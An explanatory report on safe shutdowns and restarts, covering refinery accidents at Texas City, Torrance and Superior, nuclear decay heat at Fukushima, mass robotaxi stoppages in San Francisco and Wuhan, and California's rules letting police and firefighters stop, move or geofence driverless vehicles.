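On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a unit that had been down for a month of maintenance. They pumped liquid hydrocarbons into a distillation tower for more than three hours while the valve that should have let liquid out stayed shut. The indicator showed the liquid level falling, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound.

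The tower flooded and its pressure rose until liquid erupted from a vent stack. The vapour ignited, probably at a running vehicle engine. The explosions killed 15 workers and injured 180 others, according to CSB's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*.

The mistake was to assume that a unit coming out of maintenance was ready to start. In its preliminary findings, CSB (2005) concluded that BP should not have started the tower, because of existing malfunctions. BP had also allowed work trailers as close as 121 feet (37 metres) to the point of release, and everyone who died was in or near a trailer. Temporary offices may be acceptable near an idle unit, but not near one that is starting up.

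### Torrance, 2015

The next two accidents involved *fluid catalytic cracking units*, which break heavy oil into petrol and other products. A hot powdered catalyst circulates between two connected vessels. In the reactor it meets oil vapour and becomes coated with carbon, and in the regenerator air burns the carbon off. One vessel therefore always contains flammable vapour while the other contains air.

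At ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, the unit had an idle mode called "Safe Park". In this mode, the control system stopped the oil feed and the main air blower, closed the two valves between the vessels and injected steam. Hydrocarbons stayed in the main distillation column, and the electrostatic precipitator, which cleans exhaust gas with charged plates that can spark, stayed on.

Two barriers were supposed to keep the vapour away from those sparks. Powder would settle on the closed valve and plug it, and steam would hold the reactor at a higher pressure than the column so that nothing could flow back. CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) gives the sequence of their failure in February 2015:

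| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 12:50 p.m. | Vibration in the expander, a turbine driven by exhaust gas, trips the unit into Safe Park. Within minutes the powder leaks away through a worn valve |
| Later | Operators try four times to restart the expander and fail |
| Tuesday | Managers reuse a 2012 exemption from the normal isolation rules, and workers start opening a pipe joint at the expander |
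| Wednesday morning | Steam escapes from the open joint, so workers cannot safely seal it with a metal plate |
| By 7:16 a.m. | Operators cut one of the steam flows to the reactor from about 20,000 to 7,500 pounds an hour. Hydrocarbons begin to flow back |
| 8:07 a.m. | A supervisor's gas monitor sounds, but work continues |
| About 8:40 a.m. | More monitors sound and an evacuation begins. Operators increase the steam, too late |
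| 8:48 a.m. | The precipitator explodes |

Four contractors hurt themselves as they fled. A large piece of debris landed on scaffolding around two tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid.

ExxonMobil assumed that a closed valve and a minimum steam flow would keep the vapour and air apart, but neither reading showed whether the barrier was working. Six years of abrasion had opened a gap of about 16 square inches (100 square centimetres) in the closed valve. The steam flow was well above the 2,000 pounds an hour the exemption required, but nobody had calculated whether that was enough. It had been enough in 2012, when the powder plug held, but in 2015 the plug was gone and a leaking heat exchanger had roughly doubled the pressure in the column.

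An operator asked whether the steam figure should be much higher, and a supervisor replied that the engineers had looked at it. The refinery had written procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park, but none for staying in it. The CSB concluded that directly measuring the pressure difference between the reactor and the column, with a limit that triggered a full shutdown, could have prevented the explosion.

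### Superior, 2018

Three years later, a similar unit exploded at Husky's refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, during a planned shutdown. This time air flowed towards the hydrocarbons. CSB's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022) describes an operator shutting the unit down for the first time, following a procedure that had the pressures the wrong way round.

The operator stopped the oil feed at about 5:40 a.m. on 26 April and closed both valves within ten minutes. One still showed 2 per cent open, so colleagues tightened it by hand, but it was badly eroded and the powder kept draining. By 6:16 the instrument showed no powder left in the reactor. The refinery's procedure was to keep the regenerator at a higher pressure than the reactor, but the company that licensed the technology required the opposite during a shutdown.

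The refinery's instruction was safe at the pressures of normal running. A 2015 study at the refinery found that the pressure just above the valve was about 9 pounds per square inch (psi) higher than at the top of the reactor, largely because of the weight of the powder. The regenerator ran 3 psi above the reactor, so a net 6 psi pushed powder down into the regenerator and kept air out of the reactor. Once the powder had drained away, the higher pressure in the regenerator pushed air up through the worn valve. For most of the morning the difference was between 3 and 10 psi.

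The air passed through the reactor and the main column, and a compressor drove it into vessels full of light hydrocarbons. Oxygen accumulated there until two of the vessels exploded at about 9:58 a.m. Thirty-six people were injured. Debris punctured a tank, spilling about 17,000 barrels of hot asphalt, which caught fire. The city evacuated 2,507 residents.

Husky's staff relied on closed valves to isolate one side of the unit from the other. CSB points out that valves of this type leak even when new, because their moving parts need room to expand in the heat. There may have been an early sign that air was getting through some time before 8 a.m., when oxygen readings at four boilers that burned the refinery's own gas doubled from 3 to 6 per cent. The boiler operator asked a technician to check the analysers, but the readings soon returned to normal.

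Managers had repeatedly warned the operator about the explosion at Torrance, so he switched off the precipitator at about 5:30, before he stopped the feed. But the staff did not realise that air could flow the other way, into the hydrocarbons. Switching off the precipitator could not remove the ignition source at Superior, which was probably a deposit inside the vessels that ignites on contact with oxygen.

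### When a stopped reactor still needs cooling

Some systems go on producing heat after a perfect stop. When a nuclear reactor trips, control rods end the chain reaction within seconds. The fragments of atoms that have already split are radioactive, though, and they continue to give off *decay heat* that nobody can switch off. The Way–Wigner formula, named after two physicists, gives a rough estimate:

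P/P₀ = 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where P is the decay heat, P₀ is the reactor's full thermal power, t is the number of seconds since the trip, and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. The results below are for a reactor that has run for a year at 1,380 megawatts of heat, the rating of unit 1 at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan.

| Time since the trip | Share of full power | Decay heat |
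|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 83 MW |
| 1 minute | 2.5% | 35 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 14 MW |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 6 MW |
| 1 week | 0.24% | 3 MW |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 2 MW |

The heat falls quickly at first and then very slowly. After a day it can still boil away about 8 tonnes of cold water an hour, so the fuel will eventually be uncovered and overheat unless someone replaces the water or removes the heat.

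On 11 March 2011, an earthquake struck while three of Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors were running, and all three tripped correctly. The earthquake also cut the plant's connection to the grid, so emergency diesel generators started and powered the cooling systems. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the generators and electrical equipment those three reactors depended on, and all three cores later melted. Unit 1 lost effective cooling almost at once. At unit 2, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam kept working for about three days. By the time it failed, decay heat was, by the formula, only about 0.3 per cent of full power, but that was still nearly 8 megawatts.

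The plant's designers had assumed that a tripped reactor would always have a source of electricity. For a system like this, the cooling and its power supply are part of the stop function and must survive whatever caused the trip.

### Safer shutdowns and restarts

A hold point is a step where the crew must confirm specified conditions before continuing. At Texas City, a useful one would have required the operators to show that liquid was leaving the tower before they added more. They could have done this without the faulty level indicator by comparing the volume pumped in with the volume coming out. CSB recommends that control screens display this comparison. The conference paper on automated startups describes a system in which software carries out the steps and an operator approves each continuation. This reduces slips, but software that receives a false level reading can still overfill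 a tower.

A partial shutdown, which stops only the faulty part of a plant, avoids some of the danger of restarting the rest, but the equipment must allow for it. ExxonMobil wanted to repair the expander while the rest of the unit stayed in Safe Park, but the pipework had no suitable valves for isolating the expander. The CSB notes that a metal plate between the reactor and the main column could have held back the hydrocarbons. A partial shutdown also needs its own pressure and temperature limits, and a rule for when to shut down completely.

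Closing a single valve is a weak way to isolate equipment, because the valve may leak. *Double block and bleed* is stronger. Workers close two valves in a row and open a small drain between them, so that any leakage shows up. A solid plate bolted into the pipe, called a blind, is stronger still.

Operators also need to keep watching idle equipment. In 2002 a distillation column in Pascagoula, Mississippi, exploded five weeks after its operators had shut it down and, they thought, isolated it. CSB found that steam leaking through manual valves had slowly heated 1,200 gallons of chemical left inside until it decomposed. Cooling can also cause trouble. CSB's *Management of Change* describes a refinery unit that lost power for two hours but had no steam for another ten. By then, tarry oil in a pipe had begun to solidify, and the operators could not get steam into the vessel by the normal route.

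At Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, two workers died in 2008 when a vessel exploded during a restart after a long outage. The company had installed a new control system but skipped its standard pre-startup review, and nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment. AIChE's *Be Smart Safe Restart* (2020) lists other things to check, including disabled alarms, instruments stuck from lack of use and moisture in compressed-air lines. The state of the plant depends on how it stopped, so CCPS's *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode* covers startup separately for normal, unscheduled and emergency shutdowns.

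Ostrowski and Keim recommend reviewing the startup and shutdown procedures. A team that includes experienced operators goes through each risky step and asks, for example, who performs it, when and for how long. ExxonMobil's first 27 reviews of this kind produced about 1,200 findings. By 2010 more than 90 per cent of its manufacturing sites had completed an initial round, yet five years later Torrance still had no procedure for staying in Safe Park. The method asks teams to look for undocumented practices, but it is harder for them to notice that a procedure is missing than that one is badly written.

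After a trip, no one should reset the plant until someone has diagnosed the cause. If the trip was genuine, the danger may still be present, and if it was false, the sensor is still faulty. The crew should not bypass a critical safety device to find out which it was. Waiting for a diagnosis prolongs the stop, as it did for passengers in 2019 when only a technician could restart some British trains. That delay is easier to accept in a plant that is safe while idle than in one where conditions are getting worse.

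### When operators wait too long

People who take the dangers of restarting seriously may keep a damaged plant going when they should shut it down. This happened at Torrance, where the unit spent 44 hours in Safe Park. Managers knew before the explosion that the valve was leaking, but they did not order a full shutdown. One wrote in his notes, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?", meaning the 2012 exemption.

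CSB identified four reasons for keeping the unit in Safe Park instead of shutting it down fully. Restarting from Safe Park was quicker than restarting from cold. ExxonMobil also believed that a full shutdown was an unusual operation that could expose workers to greater hazards. Nobody had analysed the danger of relying on steam alone, and no procedure required a shutdown once the powder barrier had failed. Concern about the hazards of shutting down was therefore only one cause, alongside a commercial motive and a lack of limits on staying in Safe Park.

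The explosion at Superior during a full shutdown later showed that the belief had some basis. But nobody had estimated the risk of idling instead. Suppose, using invented figures, that an extra shutdown and restart has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident, and that idling with a failed barrier has a 1 in 100,000 chance every hour. Idling for more than ten hours would then be more dangerous than the extra shutdown and restart. If the repair will require a full shutdown anyway, waiting only adds the risk of idling to the risk of the shutdown and restart.

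Delayed maintenance had also weakened the equipment. ExxonMobil expected the valve to last four or five years between overhauls but had run it for six. The leaking heat exchanger had been due for cleaning and inspection in September 2013, but workers could not isolate it while the unit ran because a valve would not close properly. The company decided to postpone the work until the next planned shutdown, in June 2015.

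The limits for an idle state should specify which readings, or how many hours, require a full shutdown, so that operators don't have to decide this during a breakdown, with production stopped and a repair half finished. Torrance's new owner has since written a procedure for Safe Park and confirmed that the steam barrier is adequate, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*. The precipitator now switches off automatically when the main air blower stops.

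## Preparing for many vehicles stopping at once

While a refinery crew usually has one troubled unit to shut down safely, a robotaxi company can have hundreds of cars stop within an hour for the same reason, with only a few dozen people to help them. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights, and on a smaller scale in the Chinese city of Wuhan in March 2026, after what police called a system failure.

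### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation belonging to the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. In its January filing to the CPUC, Waymo gave this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
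| About 5 p.m. | Requests for remote confirmation rise well above normal, and answers take longer |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up efforts to park or recall the cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except in the areas still without power |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They had the 1,593 stoppages described earlier, and in more than 96 per cent of these the car drove on by itself. The fleet also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, so most encounters with a dark junction did not end in a long stop.

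City officials described the evening very differently at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The Department of Emergency Management made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals. It also reports that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

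SFCTA's account and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both repeat the common error that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure is the number of stops, not cars. At most 829 cars could have stalled in the area, and even if all of them did, they averaged just under two stops each.

Waymo told KQED that its own roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved a car in two cases. SFCTA also counts "at least two" cars moved by responders. But Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the emergency management department, said responders were becoming "default roadside assistance", and The Voice reports her saying that they had to move many of the cars. Blocked routes and time spent on the phone are better-documented burdens on responders than moving cars.

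Waymo disputes the use of the 1,593 events as a measure of its effect on traffic. It also says that some of the retrieved cars had already parked out of the way, and that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its current rulemaking. The company blames the citywide gridlock mainly on the number of dark traffic signals, which is plausible because they also slowed human drivers and police had to direct traffic by hand.

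The CPUC had asked how long the stops lasted and whether the stopped cars had passengers. Waymo's filing gives no durations and describes only its general advice to passengers. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives again declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The 96 per cent figure is hard to interpret without durations, because a car that drove on after three minutes counts the same as one that drove on after 40.

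### How a cautious question becomes a queue

A Waymo treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. In some cases it also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it can go, and waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo adopted these checks early in its deployment. On an ordinary day the answer usually comes promptly, so the check delays the drivers behind very little.

A power cut prompts many cars to send remote staff the same request at the same time. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff can answer 80 requests a minute and the cars send 100. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so 600 requests are waiting after half an hour. A car that sends a request at that point waits 600 ÷ 80 = 7.5 minutes for an answer. Waits pass two minutes, California's threshold for an individual stoppage report, eight minutes after the surge begins. If requests fall to 60 a minute after that half-hour,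 staff need another half-hour to clear the backlog.

The same staff would have no queue on a day with 20 requests a minute. A company could therefore have excellent response times for years without learning how its service performs above 80 requests a minute.

The example assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however many cars are stuck. In a real fleet, a waiting car doesn't send new requests, so the queue levels off. If 800 cars each send one request for every 8 minutes of driving, they send 100 requests a minute when all of them are moving. Once a fifth of the fleet (160 cars) is stopped and waiting, the other 640 send only 80 requests a minute, which the staff can handle, so the queue stops growing. Each car then waits 2 minutes per request.

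If staff can answer only 40 cars a minute instead of 80, the number of cars waiting at any time triples to 480 of the 800, and each car waits six times as long, or 12 minutes.

Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, which may then need help themselves. He also suspected, while calling it speculation, that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests for help when they exceed capacity. Delays could then keep growing beyond what a staff shortage would explain.

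Waymo's representatives told the March hearing that the surge in requests also slowed answers on the first responder hotline. As a result, the city's main way of getting a stalled car moved was slower when the most cars had stalled.

### How many people answer the cars

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American developers of self-driving vehicles about their remote staff. In the published replies (Aurora, 2026), only Waymo gave a headcount. It reported about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide at any time and more than 3,000 vehicles, or one worker for about 43 vehicles. Waymo treats operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, but anyone can calculate this average from the two figures in its letter.

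Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that 70 is the number of operators on duty, so Waymo must employ more than the 70 that KQED reports. The figure dates from 17 February, two months after the power cut.

If each answer takes 30 seconds, seventy people can answer 140 questions a minute. Waymo's 7,000 crossings of dark signals, spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m., come to about 11 a minute. On these figures, a simple shortage of people does not obviously explain the backlog.

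Several explanations are possible. The crossings may have bunched together in the early evening. Stuck cars sent requests without completing a crossing, and the same workers were also serving other cities. Waymo certifies its workers for particular kinds of request, so some of the 70 may not have been able to answer this kind. Each answer may have taken several minutes on a chaotic street, or the system may have assigned requests badly, as Smith suspected. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how many requests there were and how long each one took. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to say how often their remote staff intervene.

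Much of the political argument has been about where the workers are. About half of Waymo's workers are in the Philippines, and a San Francisco supervisor asked how the company could justify relying on them in a local emergency. Waymo says the typical one-way signal delay is 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from its American centres. That difference of a tenth of a second has no practical effect when a car waits several minutes for a worker to become free. Senator Markey is preparing a bill with standards for location, signal delay, qualifications and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). His announcement does not mention capacity for a surge in requests, which was the problem on 20 December.

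### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

In Wuhan, police pointed to a failure in the robotaxi service itself, whereas the common cause in San Francisco was outside the fleet and easy to see, because the lights were out. The cars in Wuhan belonged to Apollo Go, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. According to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police began receiving reports of cars blocking roads at 8:57 p.m. and sent traffic and transport officials to the scene along with Apollo Go staff. Police reported no injuries.

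Police attributed the stop to a "system failure" and said the cause was still under investigation, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). "System failure" could mean a fault in the cars' software, a central computing service or the network between them. The estimate of at least 100 cars came from a traffic police officer in a video published by a Chinese news outlet. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* refers only to "dozens".

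Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, reports that some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads. Local media reported that some passengers were trapped for nearly two hours. A police officer said the doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Passengers can't safely walk away from a car on an elevated road with no pavement, so a fleet that uses such roads needs a way to collect passengers as well as cars.

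A few weeks later, the Chinese authorities suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide. Gioino, citing Bloomberg, reports that companies could not enlarge their fleets, begin new tests or expand to more cities. One company's failure held back its competitors too. The suspension limited how many more cars could stop at once, but it did not by itself make the cars already on the road less likely to stop together.

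The possible causes require different precautions. If a central service failed, each car needs enough equipment on board to leave the lane without it. If a software update was faulty, releasing updates to a few cars at a time would limit how many could stop. If the network failed, each car would need a second connection through another carrier or, again, the ability to pull over unaided. Companies can prepare for all three without knowing which one caused the stoppage in Wuhan.

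### Reducing the number of cars that wait

The table below applies some of the proposed remedies to the invented fleet of 800 cars, assuming that requests arrive evenly and that a car drives on when it receives an answer or reaches its time limit.

| Situation | Cars waiting at any time | Length of each wait |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 160 | 2 minutes |
| Cars ask half as often | Almost none | Seconds |
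| 600 cars instead of 800 | Almost none | Seconds |
| Staff answer 120 requests a minute | Almost none | Seconds |
| Cars wait no longer than 1 minute | 89 | 1 minute |
| The link to remote staff fails | All 800 | Until the link returns |
| The link fails, but cars wait no longer than 1 minute | 89 | 1 minute |

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce how often its cars request human checks. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context at dark signals. This addresses the cause of the queue and can work without more staff. But it also removes some human checks, and the effect on safety depends on how often those checks prevented a mistake. If one check in 10,000 stopped a dangerous crossing, removing the checks from 7,000 crossings would add an average of 0.7 dangerous crossings, or 70 if the rate were one in 100. Markey asked what share of remote sessions changed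 the car's plan, and Waymo declined to answer.

The flag is also specific to power cuts. It would not have helped the cars trapped by crowds and road closures after the July 2026 fireworks, and it would do little in a flood. A company needs a way to detect when many cars send requests for help at once, whatever the cause.

A time limit on waiting covers more cases. Aurora's trucks are supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers a request for any reason. Waymo told Markey that its cars can drive on and find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. But Waymo attributed the delays on 20 December to a backlog of requests, not a lost connection, so a fallback that starts only when the link fails would not have cleared those junctions. A car should treat a request that has gone unanswered for a minute as it would a lost link.

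After that minute, the car can cross as it would at any four-way stop if its own sensors show a clear junction. If it is too uncertain to cross, it should leave the lane, provided there is space. In solid gridlock it may be unable to do either, so a time limit works best before the streets fill up.

### Acting before the streets fill up

Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests from its cars about dead traffic signals. On 20 December, Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes after the surge, so an alert could have saved most of an hour. But the alert triggers only after cars have begun to request help, even though signals had begun to fail at noon and Waymo's own buildings lost power two hours before the surge.

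The delay happened because PG&E's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic and Waymo's procedure was to let passengers finish their trips. Leaving them on a dark street would have been a poor alternative. A company can avoid choosing between delay and stranding passengers by refusing new trips once a set number of traffic signals have been dark for, say, 30 minutes, while cars with passengers continue to their destinations. The rule should not depend on a forecast of when the power will return.

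After suspending the service, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. This is better than sending every car back at once, because a car returning to a depot has to cross more junctions without working traffic lights and may send more requests to remote staff. The depots may also have no power for charging. A fleet operator should choose temporary parking places in advance, spread across the city and away from fire stations, hospitals and the main routes between them.

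Operators can also limit the number of cars to what their remote staff can support. In the example, 80 answers a minute are enough for 640 cars during a blackout. A permanent limit at that level would idle a fifth of the fleet on ordinary days to prepare for a rare event. A temporary limit would keep those cars idle for much less time. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote workers are and will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre if necessary. Making fewer robotaxis available helps only if it starts early, because withdrawing a car that is already stuck does not clear the road.

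Extra staff can help if they are trained and available within minutes. Waymo has four remote assistance centres and can transfer work between them if one goes down, but this doesn't add capacity when all four are working and the cars send more requests than staff can handle. Waymo's representatives told the March hearing that the company had improved its staffing for major incidents, but they would not say how many people it had added.

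The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Suppose that 8 of the 160 waiting cars are on routes that emergency vehicles need. At 80 requests a minute, staff who take those cars first can answer all eight in about six seconds. In a first-come, first-served queue, those cars could wait up to two minutes. Smith similarly points out that when robotaxis block each other, staff may have to free one car before the next can move. Software that handles each car separately will miss this order.

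### Retrieving the remaining cars and rehearsing the plan

Even if more than 96 per cent of stops end without a visit, the rest can occupy a recovery team all night. Suppose that a company has 10 crews and each retrieval takes 45 minutes. Clearing 63 cars would take more than five hours, and the crews would have to drive through the same gridlock. One idea raised at the March hearing was to pay workers from delivery services such as DoorDash to help stalled cars. They might reach some cars sooner, but they would need training and a safe way to move a car that its software can't move.

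As a last resort, Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph to get it out of a bad position. Waymo has a more limited tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training. Either tool could reduce the number of stopped cars that staff have to visit in person. Both need a working connection to the car and an available operator, so neither replaces a car's ability to pull over on its own.

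A drill should combine failures that would happen together in a real disaster. Smith points out that if the power cut had also taken down wireless communications, Waymo's cars could not have received remote help. A company could first simulate an evening with the traffic signals dark, the wireless link failing intermittently, half the remote staff unavailable and a depot without power. It could then rehearse the human tasks with the city, including phone calls to the hotline and the recovery of cars from named streets. The most useful measure would be how long it takes to clear every emergency route.

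Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley had called for emergency planning that covers situations in which remote staff and recovery crews are overwhelmed. A federal advisory committee, since disbanded, recommended similar planning in late 2024. San Francisco's supervisors have asked Waymo and city agencies to work with the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) on emergency protocols, using a federal road safety grant.

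## Giving police and firefighters power to move or stop driverless vehicles

The first person to reach a badly placed driverless car is often a police officer or firefighter, who has no driver to wave on and needs another way to control the car. Four powers can help: ordering the car to stop, ordering it to leave, keeping a whole fleet out of an area, and taking the controls or pushing the car aside.

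The power police and firefighters need depends on the situation. They need to stop a car that is about to drive over a fire hose, but move one that is blocking an ambulance. Closing an area to a fleet prevents more cars from arriving, but it does not remove a car that has already broken down there.

California has rules for all four. Assemblymember Phil Ting (2024) announced the signing of his bill, AB 1777, on 27 September 2024. The section it added to the state's Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces, took effect on 1 July 2026. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted permit rules with the same duties, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, on 28 April 2026.

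### Who can use each power, and how fast it works

| Power | Who may use it | Channel | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a car to stop | Any emergency response official | The company's emergency phone line, or a voice link in the car | 30 seconds to answer, none for stopping |
| Order a car to leave | Any emergency response official | The same phone line or voice link | 30 seconds to answer, none for moving |
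| Keep a fleet out of an area | Any emergency response official | A message to the company that identifies the area | Two minutes for the company to instruct its cars, none for the cars to leave |
| Take the controls or push the car | Police and firefighters, if the car has an override; other officials if the remote operator allows it | Controls in the car, or the remote operator | None |

The term "emergency response official" includes dispatchers, police and other first responders, so a paramedic can phone the company and ask to move a car. But the company's duty to give access to an override covers only law enforcement and firefighters. Ambulance crews may be stuck behind the car, so companies should train them as well.

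The 30-second limit applies only to answering the call, so a company can meet it and still take 20 minutes to move the car. The limit still matters because it rules out waits like the 53 minutes a San Francisco employee spent on hold during the December 2025 power cut. The person who answers must also know the situation of every driverless car the company has on public roads, whereas the DMV's version requires knowledge only of "the autonomous vehicle". The broader wording is more useful in a mass stoppage, when a dispatcher may need to know which of several cars is blocking a route.

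The remote operator must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If the car's steering has failed or its software cannot find a path, ordering it to leave will not work, and someone has to move it by hand.

The law requires companies to provide override access and training only if their cars have an override. Cannon (2026) overstates this duty in *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, reporting that companies must provide override systems. Waymo's cars have an override, but Zoox's purpose-built car has no steering wheel, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026).

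Heavy goods vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, which are the hardest for a crew to push, are exempt from the voice link and override requirements. Their makers must still staff the phone line and obey orders to avoid an area.

### Closing an area to a whole fleet

Under the law, an official can order a company's driverless vehicles to leave or avoid an area by sending an *emergency geofencing message*. The official can identify the area by street address, junction or coordinates, and must state how long the order lasts. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

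The statute sets no deadline for cars to leave the area, although Cannon reports that they must be out within those two minutes. If a company uses the full two minutes and one of its cars is 500 metres from the edge of the area in traffic moving at 10 km/h, the car will take another three minutes to get out, five minutes after the message. A commander who expects the area to be clear after two minutes may send an engine down a street that still has robotaxis in it.

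The California DMV described the duty more strictly when it announced the rules. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that any car inside the zone must leave, no others may enter, and the DMV may restrict or suspend a permit over a violation. A company could therefore send the direction on time and still face action over a car that stayed.

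Agencies also have to prepare before they can use this power. After an agency gives notice that it wants to send these messages, a company has 30 business days, about six weeks, to supply the necessary information. A fire department that first gives notice during a wildfire may not be able to send messages until the fire is out. The department also has to contact every company separately, because each message goes to one manufacturer.

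Ordering driverless cars to leave an area can itself create traffic. If 40 cars turn round at once, some will meet the fire engines coming in. The official who draws the boundary should keep the cars off the emergency route, or tell the company which streets they should use to leave. Before moving the cars, the company should also check for passengers, since some may be trying to escape the emergency.

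### Notices of noncompliance

Since 1 July, police officers have been able to issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law. The notice records the alleged violation, the time, the place and the number plate, and confirms that the car was driving itself. An officer who stops the car leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene.

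Under the DMV's rule, the company has 72 hours to send the department the notice or information about the incident, or 24 hours if the officer marks the notice for priority review because the car seemed dangerous. Covington, a law firm, describes the duty as responding within 72 hours. The rule sets no fine, but the notice gives the DMV a reason to investigate, and the department can ask for sensor data and video.

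The DMV's other penalties can hurt a company much more. The agency can reduce a fleet, limit where or when it operates, or require a person in each car, and it can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". California used that phrase when it ordered Waymo off its freeways, though not over a failure to follow an emergency crew's instructions. Before these rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which a regulator may hesitate to do over a few blocked streets.

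Outsiders cannot easily tell how often officers use these powers. The rule on notices does not require the DMV to publish them, and companies send their quarterly reports of immobilised cars to the department. Companies also certify their own compliance with the emergency duties when they seek to renew or expand a permit. A fire department can get independent evidence by recording when each call was made, when someone answered and when the car moved.

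### What an officer does at a stalled car

Each company has to publish a *first responder interaction plan*, review it at least once a year and update it after incidents. The California DMV rules list what the plan must explain but leave the order of steps to the company. For a car blocking a road, the required contents fit this sequence:

1. **Approach the car and check its mode.** The plan has to explain how to approach safely and how to recognise that the car is driving itself, including from an indicator in the cabin.
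2. **Contact the company.** The officer uses the car's voice link or the emergency phone line, gives the location and asks the remote operator to hold the car still.
3. **Look for people.** The plan covers how to find passengers and help them out. The officer should also look under and around the car, because the Cruise robotaxi in 2023 dragged a pedestrian whom its software had lost track of.
4. **Ask the operator to move it.** A specific destination, such as the car park on the left, is more useful than an instruction to clear the road.
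5. **Take over if that fails.** The officer switches off the automated mode, confirms that it is off, and drives the car or otherwise removes it from the lane.
6. **Call a tow truck if it won't move.** The plan has to include safety advice for towing and instructions for disconnecting the electrical power.

Step 5 includes a check that someone in a hurry might skip. If the automated mode is still on, the car could start to move while a firefighter is standing in front of it. Even if the car has stopped, the operator should confirm over the voice link that it will not resume by itself.

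The rules set no limit on how long to wait at step 4 before going on to step 5. A department should set its own in advance, perhaps one minute when an ambulance is waiting. Otherwise an officer may spend several minutes talking to a remote worker who keeps expecting the car to move.

### The two incidents in Austin

At about 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a Waymo on its way to collect a passenger stopped across a street in downtown Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting. Accounts differ on how it left. The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* reports that a police officer spoke to the company through the car's speakers and got the company to move the car to a nearby parking garage. Captain Christa Stedman of the county's ambulance service said the officer followed established protocol and "was able to quickly move the vehicle".

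The two accounts may describe the same event, since an officer who has a company move a car could loosely be said to have moved it. But a trainer would draw different lessons from each. If the company moved the car, the officer depended on a working link and an available remote worker, both of which can be scarce in a citywide emergency. An officer who drove the car needed access to the controls and had to know how to use them.

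The man who had ordered the car said it blocked emergency vehicles for a couple of minutes. A highway patrol officer moved the Waymo near the Redwood City fire after about 30 minutes. The shorter delay suggests that the training worked, but a couple of minutes is still a long time for a shooting victim who is losing blood.

The car's pick-up point was near the scene, so a geofence might have kept it away altogether, but a dispatcher would have had to send the message early. California's two-minute limit for instructing a fleet is about as long as the whole obstruction lasted, so waiting until a car was in the way would have gained nothing.

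On 14 September 2026, an empty Waymo got into a slow standoff with an Austin fire engine that had its lights flashing and was trying to turn into a hotel driveway. A hotel guest filmed it, according to AutoSpies, whose account does not establish how long the standoff lasted, whether it delayed help to anyone or how it ended.

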